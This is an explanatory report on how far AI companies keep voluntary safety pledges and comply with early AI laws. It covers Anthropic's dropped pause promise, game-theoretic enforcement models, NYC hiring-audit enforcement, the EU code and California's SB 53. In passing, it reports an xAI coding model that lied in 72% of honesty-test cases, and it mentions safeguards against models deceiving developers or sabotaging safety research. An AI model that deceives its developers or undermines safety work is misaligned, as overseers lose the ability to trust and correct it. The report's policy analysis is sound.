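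| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Framework text, 2025 | Overall practice, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

The three assessments rank companies in a similar order but give them very different scores, mainly because they use different criteria. OpenAI could show that it had done most of what a loosely worded pledge required, but its own framework commits it to about a third of what the standards of nuclear power or aviation would require.

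### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to put specified safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, and to pause development and deployment if it could not do so. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached such a level, so it activated stricter safeguards, including software that blocks requests and answers related to biological and chemical weapons.

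Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, drops the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Existing safeguards stay, but the policy now only recommends security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, which the old version required at higher levels of ability. In exchange, Anthropic promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

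In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out before they end.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
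- Some of the safeguards for more capable models may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

These reasons rest on the race model's argument that a developer that pauses alone loses to less careful rivals. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it had to either pause or break the promise.

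Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also wrote that the old policy put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold can avoid a pause by finding that it has not, so a stricter promise gives it a stronger reason to read its own test results favourably.

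*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely consider the rewrite a broken commitment, and that some now regard all such pledges as worthless. The policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the original policy, worried that without binary thresholds, risk could rise gradually and never trigger an alarm.

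Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, first viewed Anthropic's policy change negatively but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic had never promised to pause unconditionally, because earlier versions of its policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They doubted that it would ever have paused, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it will not honour. They still expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas a report that admits high risk while defending a release will probably attract less attention. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was binding, and for doing too little to push for the regulation that, by its own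 argument, is needed.

The case for candour is reasonable, but it supports the critics on the value of pledges. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, outsiders could learn little from its promise about how it would act under pressure. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy models whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, and the new policy is hard to reconcile with that pledge.

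### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic widened its exit clause in stages. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. Both versions started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if others were careless. Since 2026, Anthropic has started from weaker safeguards and promised to do more in particular circumstances.

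An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the document by the end of May 2026.

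OpenAI has an exit clause as well. The April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

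In the commitment model, a company's precautions also depend on what its rival does, but a penalty backs the agreement. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors has no penalty, and one careless company is enough to suspend it. The promise also requires strong evidence of what competitors do, which outside assessments rarely provide. Unlike the model's signatories, though, Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do.

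Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to do the same, but a common cause, such as stronger competition, could also explain why all four retreated.

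### Which promises companies keep

The individual indicators in the White House study show what companies were most willing to do, or at least to document.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Have outsiders red-team the model | 8 |
| Red-team the model internally | 7 |
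| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share non-public risk information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which also helps to market the model. All of them belonged to a government-run consortium on AI safety, and membership alone earned a point. Only five published safety evaluations, which cost money and may make the company look bad.

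Cost and commercial value do not fully explain which pledges companies kept. Helping citizens understand AI would be cheap and good for a company's image, yet none of the 16 companies earned the point for it. Eight showed no evidence of either a bounty for AI flaws or an existing scheme that covered their AI systems, even though bug bounties work better when more people know about them. Companies may have fallen short on both promises more through neglect than by calculation. They also sometimes accept real costs. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that new models might help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic found the cost of its safeguards reasonable, and none of the three had to give up a release.

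AI companies have been worse at keeping promises that could block a release. Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that xAI pledged in its August 2025 framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied in 72% of cases, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

In February 2026, OpenAI classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its own framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts found the wording unambiguous. In both cases, the company was free to interpret a rule it had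 written, and nobody had the authority to overrule it before the release.

This record broadly fits the prediction that pledges hold only if someone punishes breaches, but it is a weak test. Companies were most reliable when keeping a promise also benefited them, and they dropped or reinterpreted promises that threatened a product. But companies that keep their security measures secret would score low on protecting model weights even if they all complied. Companies may have strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they feared public blame, which is itself a sanction, or because they feared a disaster with their own product enough to act without one. A fair test would compare similar pledges with and without a penalty, and the laws that now make companies' own frameworks binding come closer to allowing that comparison.

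## How inspection and penalties set compliance with a mandate

A law can add the penalty that the voluntary pledges lacked, but a penalty deters a company only if somebody is likely to discover the breach. A company that cares only about money complies with a mandate if

chance of detection × sanction > cost of complying

In the earlier audit example, every unaudited company was certain to be fined, so a fine above 2 led every developer to buy an audit that cost 2. If inspectors catch only one unaudited company in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 to have the same effect. If they also wrongly fine 4% of the companies that did buy an audit, buying one lowers the chance of a fine by only six percentage points, and the fine has to exceed 33.

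Heavy fines can make up for rare inspections only up to a point, because no company can pay more than it owns and laws often cap fines. The chance of detection therefore still matters, and it depends on whether inspectors have a reason to look. Several recent models of AI regulation are attempts to explain when they do.

### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations whose members learn by copying more successful peers in their own population. Users decide whether to trust and use an AI product, developers decide whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce those rules or save the expense. The regulators may be private audit firms that work for a government and have their own profits to protect.

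A developer earns b_P if a user adopts its product, and complying costs it c_P whether or not the user does. The developer pays a penalty u if a user adopts an unsafe product while the regulator is active. A user gains b_U from a safe product and ε × b_U from an unsafe one, where ε is negative if the product does more harm than good. Regulators receive funding b_R when users adopt. Enforcing costs a regulator c_R, and punishing a developer costs a further v.

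Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. An unsafe developer pays the penalty with probability xz, so the advantage of complying is uxz − c_P. Developers are indifferent when this equals zero, which gives the share of active regulators needed for compliance:

z = c_P/(ux)

This is the basic condition again, with xz as the chance of detection and u as the sanction. Suppose complying costs 0.5 and the penalty is 1.5. If all users trust, developers comply once more than a third of regulators enforce. If half of users trust, more than two thirds of regulators must enforce. If fewer than a third of users trust, even full enforcement is not enough, because regulators in the model penalize only products that people use.

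Each share follows its own replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × b_U[y + ε(1 − y)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y) × [uxz − c_P]

dz/dt = z(1 − z) × [−c_R − x(1 − y)v]

In this model, enforcing the mandate costs a regulator money and brings it nothing, so regulators eventually stop enforcing it and compliance dies out too, however large the penalty is. Users then keep using unsafe AI if it still benefits them and abandon it if it harms them.

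### Why enforcement lapses when it works

Alalawi and colleagues next suppose that the government pays regulators a reward, b_fo, for each unsafe developer they catch. The last bracket then becomes x(1 − y)(b_fo − v) − c_R. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, enforcing costs 0.5 and all users trust, regulators gain from enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. Combined with the developers' condition, this produces a cycle.

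| Safe developers | Active regulators | Expected penalty (complying costs 0.5) | Expected net reward (enforcing costs 0.5) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 | compliance and enforcement both rise |
| 90% | 60% | 0.9 | 0.15 | enforcement falls |
| 90% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.15 | compliance falls too |
| 40% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.9 | enforcement recovers |

When nearly all developers work safely, regulators find few violations and enforcement looks like a waste of money. Regulators then cut back on enforcement, developers learn that unsafe work goes unpunished, and violations rise until enforcement is worth the money again.

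The starting point determines how widely compliance and enforcement swing, but not their averages. Compliance returns to its initial level over a full cycle, so the advantage of complying must average zero, which requires enforcement to average one third. By the same reasoning, compliance averages two thirds, or 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v) in general.

That formula does not include the size of the penalty. Doubling the penalty from 1.5 to 3 would halve average enforcement to one sixth but leave average compliance at two thirds, because regulators would cut back enforcement sooner. To raise average compliance, a government would have to make enforcement cheaper or the reward larger. This result assumes that regulators work only for the reward. If an agency has a fixed budget and a legal duty to inspect, its effort need not fall when violations do, and a larger penalty deters violations as the basic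 condition predicts.

The cycle also depends on users. In some of the simulations, too few people trusted AI at the start, so regulators had nothing to gain from enforcing the rules, developers ignored them, and adoption fell to zero.

Alalawi and colleagues find that enforcement can continue even after all developers comply if users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only where the regulator enforces. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, enforcing leaves a regulator 3.5 better off even when every developer is safe, so it still has a reason to enforce. If enforcing costs 5, it leaves the regulator 1 worse off, and enforcement lapses. In simulations with 100 members in each population, users, developers and regulators could all cooperate at the lower cost, but not reliably at the higher one.

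This solution requires users to learn which regulators are diligent, perhaps from academics or the press. It also requires a regulator's income to depend on how many people use the products it oversees. That could be true of a private certifier, but a tax-funded agency would keep its budget even if users lost faith in it.

### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* replaces the regulators with a fixed penalty and lets users inspect products over repeated rounds, though each inspection lowers the user's payoff. A user may check every time, never check, or check until the developer has been safe for several rounds and then only occasionally.

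Checks by users can make up for a penalty that is smaller than the cost of safety. In one set of simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 0.5 per round and the penalty is 0.1 per round. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from each user. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of 0.39 from a user who checks and leaves after the first round. If all other users adopt without checking, a developer earns more by being safe once about 12% of users check.

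But users have a reason to stop checking when developers are safe, just as regulators had a reason to stop enforcing. In these simulations, a safe product was worth 4 to a user. When checking cost very little, developers became safe and stayed that way. At a cost of 0.5, checking and safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, developers became unsafe and users stopped using the technology.

The way the simulated users learned made a large difference. When they learned by trial and error instead of imitation and checking had a cost of 1, enough of them kept checking to sustain safe development. At a cost of 2, safe development collapsed, although with more experimentation 56% of developers remained safe. Nobody knows which kind of learning better describes real customers.

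In this model, a check always reveals whether the product is unsafe. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they can hardly tell whether its developer guards the model weights or has skipped a test for knowledge of biological weapons. To find out, they depend on somebody with access to the company.

### Paying auditors for what they prevent

Governments may rely on private auditors for that access, and must then decide what to pay them for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) adds auditors to the race model, in which companies gain speed by skipping precautions. Every company must hire an auditor. A careful auditor invests in staff and tools, which lowers its profit by 1, and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless auditor catches none. The government cannot tell which kind an auditor is, but each company knows which kind it has before deciding how safely to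 work.

One scheme pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Another, which Bova calls a vigilant incentive, pays every auditor in advance and takes the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. The payoffs below are for a payment of 1.2 and follow from the formulas in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), an earlier version of the study.

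| Companies' conduct | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, careless auditors earn more in every row. A bounty above 1.67 would make careful work profitable while companies were unsafe, but companies in the dilemma zone do better by working safely when they face a careful auditor. The auditor then catches nobody and gets nothing for the money it spent. In the simulations, auditors stopped investing and companies in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe, even with more spending on bounties.

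In Alalawi and colleagues' model, the reward for catching developers is also a bounty, but it produces a cycle instead of a permanent lapse. This is because developers there learn about enforcement only by seeing who prospers, whereas the companies in Bova's model see how careful their auditor is and adjust before it can catch them.

The vigilant incentive rewards auditors for deterring unsafe conduct, whether or not they catch anyone. If companies would misbehave under a careless auditor, a careful one earns 0.2 and a careless one earns nothing. The payment must exceed (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²), where r_l and r_h are the profits of careless and careful auditors without any payment, and p_l is the careless auditor's detection rate. This minimum is 1 here, but it would rise to 1.33 if careless auditors caught half of all unsafe companies, because they would lose the payment less often.

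The scheme has weak points, some of which the table shows. If companies are safe whatever the auditor does, a careless auditor keeps the full 1.2 because there is no unsafe conduct to miss. Auditors may then relax and unsafe conduct may return, which is one reason some auditors remained careless in the simulations. A payment above about 2.8 makes careful auditing profitable even if companies remain unsafe, so auditors also slow companies down where the risk is low. The benefits were also weaker with ten AI companies than with fifty, and frontier AI has even fewer leading developers.

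The scheme depends most on the government eventually learning what an auditor missed, so Bova expects governments to monitor AI incidents themselves. This could work for frequent, visible failures, but if the danger is a rare catastrophe, an auditor could be careless for years before an incident exposed it.

### A weak rule on one of two companies

In the models described so far, more enforcement makes developers safer. But Laufer and colleagues describe a game between two companies in which a mandate can backfire even if both obey it. One company (the generalist) develops a general-purpose model, and the other (the specialist) adapts it. Each decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. Customers pay more for a product that is safer or performs better, and the two companies share the revenue.

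In the main numerical example, each unit of safety in the final product brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. A company that adds *a* units of safety pays *a*². Performance works the same way and does not affect the cost of safety, so the calculation can start with safety alone.

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the cost of one more unit equals its half share of the revenue that unit would bring in, which happens at 0.25. The product's safety level is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875, which is its 0.25 share of revenue minus 0.0625 in costs.

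Now suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The law still lowers safety by a fifth, because the generalist moves first and knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 by itself if necessary. If the generalist adds nothing, it earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost, which is slightly more than it earned before.

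| Minimum safety required of the specialist | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The generalist earns half the required minimum if it adds nothing, and it prefers to add nothing once the minimum exceeds 0.375. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore makes the product less safe than no rule would. A minimum of 0.6 makes the product safer, but the specialist loses 0.06 on safety and stays in business only because it earns money from performance.

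A rule that binds both companies can do much better. If it requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. An informal promise could not achieve this because it would not be credible. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25, and the generalist, expecting this, would not invest 0.5.

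Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires whenever costs are quadratic, as in this example, and each company would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. The proof also holds if investing in safety makes performance more expensive, up to a limit. In simulations, the effect persisted even when the companies could renegotiate how they share revenue. A rule on the generalist alone never backfired. If customers paid nothing for safety, a weak rule would have no voluntary investment to displace.

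The result also depends on the specialist being able to add whatever safety the generalist leaves out. A specialist could plausibly add a filter that blocks bad medical advice, but a small company may not know how to remove dangerous knowledge that the general model acquired in training. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge findings that adapting a model for performance can make it less safe, an effect their analysis excludes. If specialists cannot add the missing safety, a rule on them alone might drive them out of the market instead of letting the generalist free-ride.

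### Meeting only the visible requirement

The backfiring model assumes that the regulator can measure safety, but in practice the company often controls the evidence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that chooses how much to reduce the risk of harm and how auditable to make its system, meaning how easily others can gather evidence about it. A business customer buys only if auditability reaches a required minimum. The customer can then monitor the system, but monitoring is of little use if switching to another vendor is expensive.

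The vendor meets only the minimum for auditability, because more evidence would expose it to more penalties. It then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. If that reduction falls short of what would be best for society, Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance, a form of symbolic compliance that arises without any intention to deceive.

In the example, the chance of harm starts at 0.6 and the penalty is 1. Reducing the risk by e costs e²/2, so the vendor reduces it until e equals the penalty it expects to avoid per unit of risk removed. The minimum auditability of 0.2 gives an 18% chance of evidence, so without monitoring the vendor would reduce the risk by only 0.18. Monitoring increases this reduction by producing more evidence and by giving the vendor a further reason to reduce harm, since customers monitor less closely when the risk is lower.

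| Setting | Monitoring by the customer | Risk removed | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is costly, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is cheap, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is cheap, independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The vendor's auditability is 0.2 in all three settings, so a regulator who read only the vendor's documents could not tell the settings apart. Making it easier to switch removes only about a quarter of the risk that remains in the first setting. An independent audit removes all of it, and could do so at less than half the strength shown in the table, however hard it is to switch. Mandatory incident reports or liability for the harm itself would have the same effect if they added as much to the expected penalty.

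The same formulas imply that raising the auditability minimum from 0.2 to about 0.92 would also remove all the risk, if vendors still found it worthwhile to sell. The model is therefore an argument against documentation requirements only when they are low. Burnat and Davidson distinguish documents that the provider controls from a regulator's power to investigate, and the EU AI Act contains both. They also warn that an audit can become a formality if the auditor lacks independence or access.

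Burnat and Davidson say the White House scores are consistent with their prediction. Those scores measured what companies published rather than how much harm their systems caused, so they cannot show that companies did less than would be best for society. The fall to zero risk in the last setting is an artefact of the formula, in which each unit of effort removes the same amount of risk until none is left.

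### What nobody has measured

None of these models bases its numbers on data from AI regulation. Bova tested whether the results changed with the number of companies and how strongly companies imitate success, and *Trust or Check?* compared several ways of learning. These tests show whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions, but not whether regulators or companies behave as the models assume. Burnat and Davidson describe their example as illustrative, and Alalawi and colleagues leave testing against real behavior to future work.

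The most important missing number is the chance that an inspector detects a breach, which is hard to estimate because nobody counts the breaches that inspectors miss. A year without penalties could mean that every company complied or that nobody looked, and in Alalawi and colleagues' cycle a low number of violations can precede a collapse in enforcement. Planned tests could help distinguish these possibilities. For example, a regulator could inspect some companies at random and compare the results with those of its usual inspections.

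All the models also leave out mistaken penalties for companies that complied. This matters for AI because rules often require "adequate" or "reasonable" precautions, and a careful company may not know whether an inspector will agree that it took them. As the first calculation showed, penalizing compliant companies weakens deterrence even if violators are caught just as often.

Burnat and Davidson suggest studying industries that introduce purchasing requirements at different times, or customers who move to a new vendor when switching becomes easier. They caution that simple comparisons could mislead, because industries with stronger audits may also have had greater risks from the start. A study would need to follow the same industries before and after a rule change, and to measure harm separately from the documents companies produce to show compliance.

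## How far AI companies have complied with the first AI laws

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare case in which outsiders can roughly estimate what share of breaches inspectors detect. The law, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants. Its record is only indirect evidence about frontier developers, but researchers have studied the law far more closely than the newer frontier AI laws in the European Union and several American states.

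### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool for racial and gender bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish results that show bias, keep using the tool unchanged, and still comply.

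For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

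These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit might not need one. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight its recruiters gave the score. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters use the score, so they cannot treat a missing audit as a breach, a problem Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

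Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law. A count of audits would miss this change in behaviour. The count was also incomplete, since the employers' answers revealed two audit reports that the students had not found. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other industries may differ.

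A longer search found more audits but still few employers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 reports containing 116 audits by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers overwrote their earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address.

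The published results may also be unusually favourable. American regulators often use a rule of thumb that a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. If half of male applicants advance, at least 40% of female applicants should too. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected fell below four-fifths. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fail this test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

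Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit result, since it could draw the federal regulator's attention or help a rejected applicant sue. Employers who comply therefore take on this legal risk as well as paying the auditor's fee. The maximum fine for a single violation lasting a year is $547,500, but Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

### What the city's inspectors missed

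In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received very few, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even with a working helpline, few applicants would know that a tool covered by the law had screened them.

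The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the department's finding, the department detected about 6% of them. At that rate, the expected fine is about $88 a day, even if the department charges the maximum of $1,500 a day.

This estimate is rough because some of the 17 might not survive a legal challenge, and all 32 companies had at least published an audit. An employer that published nothing would probably be harder to catch, because the department would first have to show that the employer used a covered tool.

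The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This is weak reassurance, because the department rarely looked for violations and missed most of the potential ones when it did. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

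It is unclear whether the department could have acted proactively under the existing law. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement.

The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, plans for 71 more staff and a research division of 36 people to help build cases. In September 2026 the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, though that case concerned workers' pay.

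### The European code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. The accompanying code of practice has chapters on transparency and copyright for all these developers, and a third on safety and security for those with the most advanced models. A company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it meets these duties, as TechInformed reported.

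About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). Meta refused, arguing that the code restricts innovation. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called other parts overreach. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, and listed xAI as having signed only the single chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were still absent. At least one company, Accexible, had been on the list in April but was no longer there.

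These signatures measure adoption of the code, not compliance with the Act, and companies have reasons to sign that are unrelated to safety. Signatories get legal certainty that companies that decline do not, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

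This leniency encourages companies to sign the code, but it gives signatories less reason to comply, because violations are less likely to be detected and are punished less severely. The leniency makes sense if the code reveals enough about signatories' conduct to make up for less inspection. The code requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office each update of their safety frameworks, but a framework describes what a company plans to do and doesn't show whether it has done it.

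During the first year, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act. Since 2 August 2026, it can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same companies had the same duties before and after that date, so researchers could study the effect of penalties by comparing what developers did in each period. No such comparison appears to exist yet. Counting signatures would not show the effect, because most of the companies signed a year before the Commission could impose fines.

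### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimates that this covers five to eight companies.

Each of these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must then follow the framework and make no misleading statements about its compliance. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes several further duties:

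- All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months.
- Large developers must publish the results of safety assessments before they release a new frontier model.

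The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can seek it, but employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it has no compliance record yet. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach.

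Such laws give companies a reason to promise less, and Gallagher argues that Anthropic did so. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. On this account, the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was never enforceable in California. Anthropic may have had other reasons for keeping two documents.

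Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. SB 53 requires them to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, but not to list each commitment that changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive framework versions and checked whether the companies' announcements disclosed the changes. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The announcements left out 30% of material changes if mentioning the general type of commitment counted as disclosure, and 64% if they had to make clear whether the commitment was strengthened or weakened. On the stricter test, they left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

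These percentages do not measure breaches of SB 53, which requires no such list, and some of the revisions predate the law. An AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the results individually, but no second person coded them independently.

A marked-up copy showing every edit would make changes much easier to find. Anthropic already publishes such copies for its voluntary policy. For its legal compliance framework, it publishes a list of changes but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

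### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models highly capable in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to prevent behavior such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that indirect tests and its internal experts had indicated GPT‑5.3‑Codex could not. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* also says that OpenAI treated the model as having reached the high level in cybersecurity, but lacked definitive evidence that it had.

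The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding appears to have followed, so the case remains an allegation.

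OpenAI had last revised its framework in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53. Vague wording in a voluntary policy had few consequences then, but whether the company owes a penalty can now depend on it. Companies could respond by writing clearer rules or narrower ones, and SB 53 allows both.

The allegation was possible because OpenAI had published its framework and a safety report on the model. Breaches are harder to detect when a company doesn't publish the evidence, as with an update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, the updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the model Google said it was based on.

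Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run more. If it ran them before the release, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

### Detection, discretion and penalties

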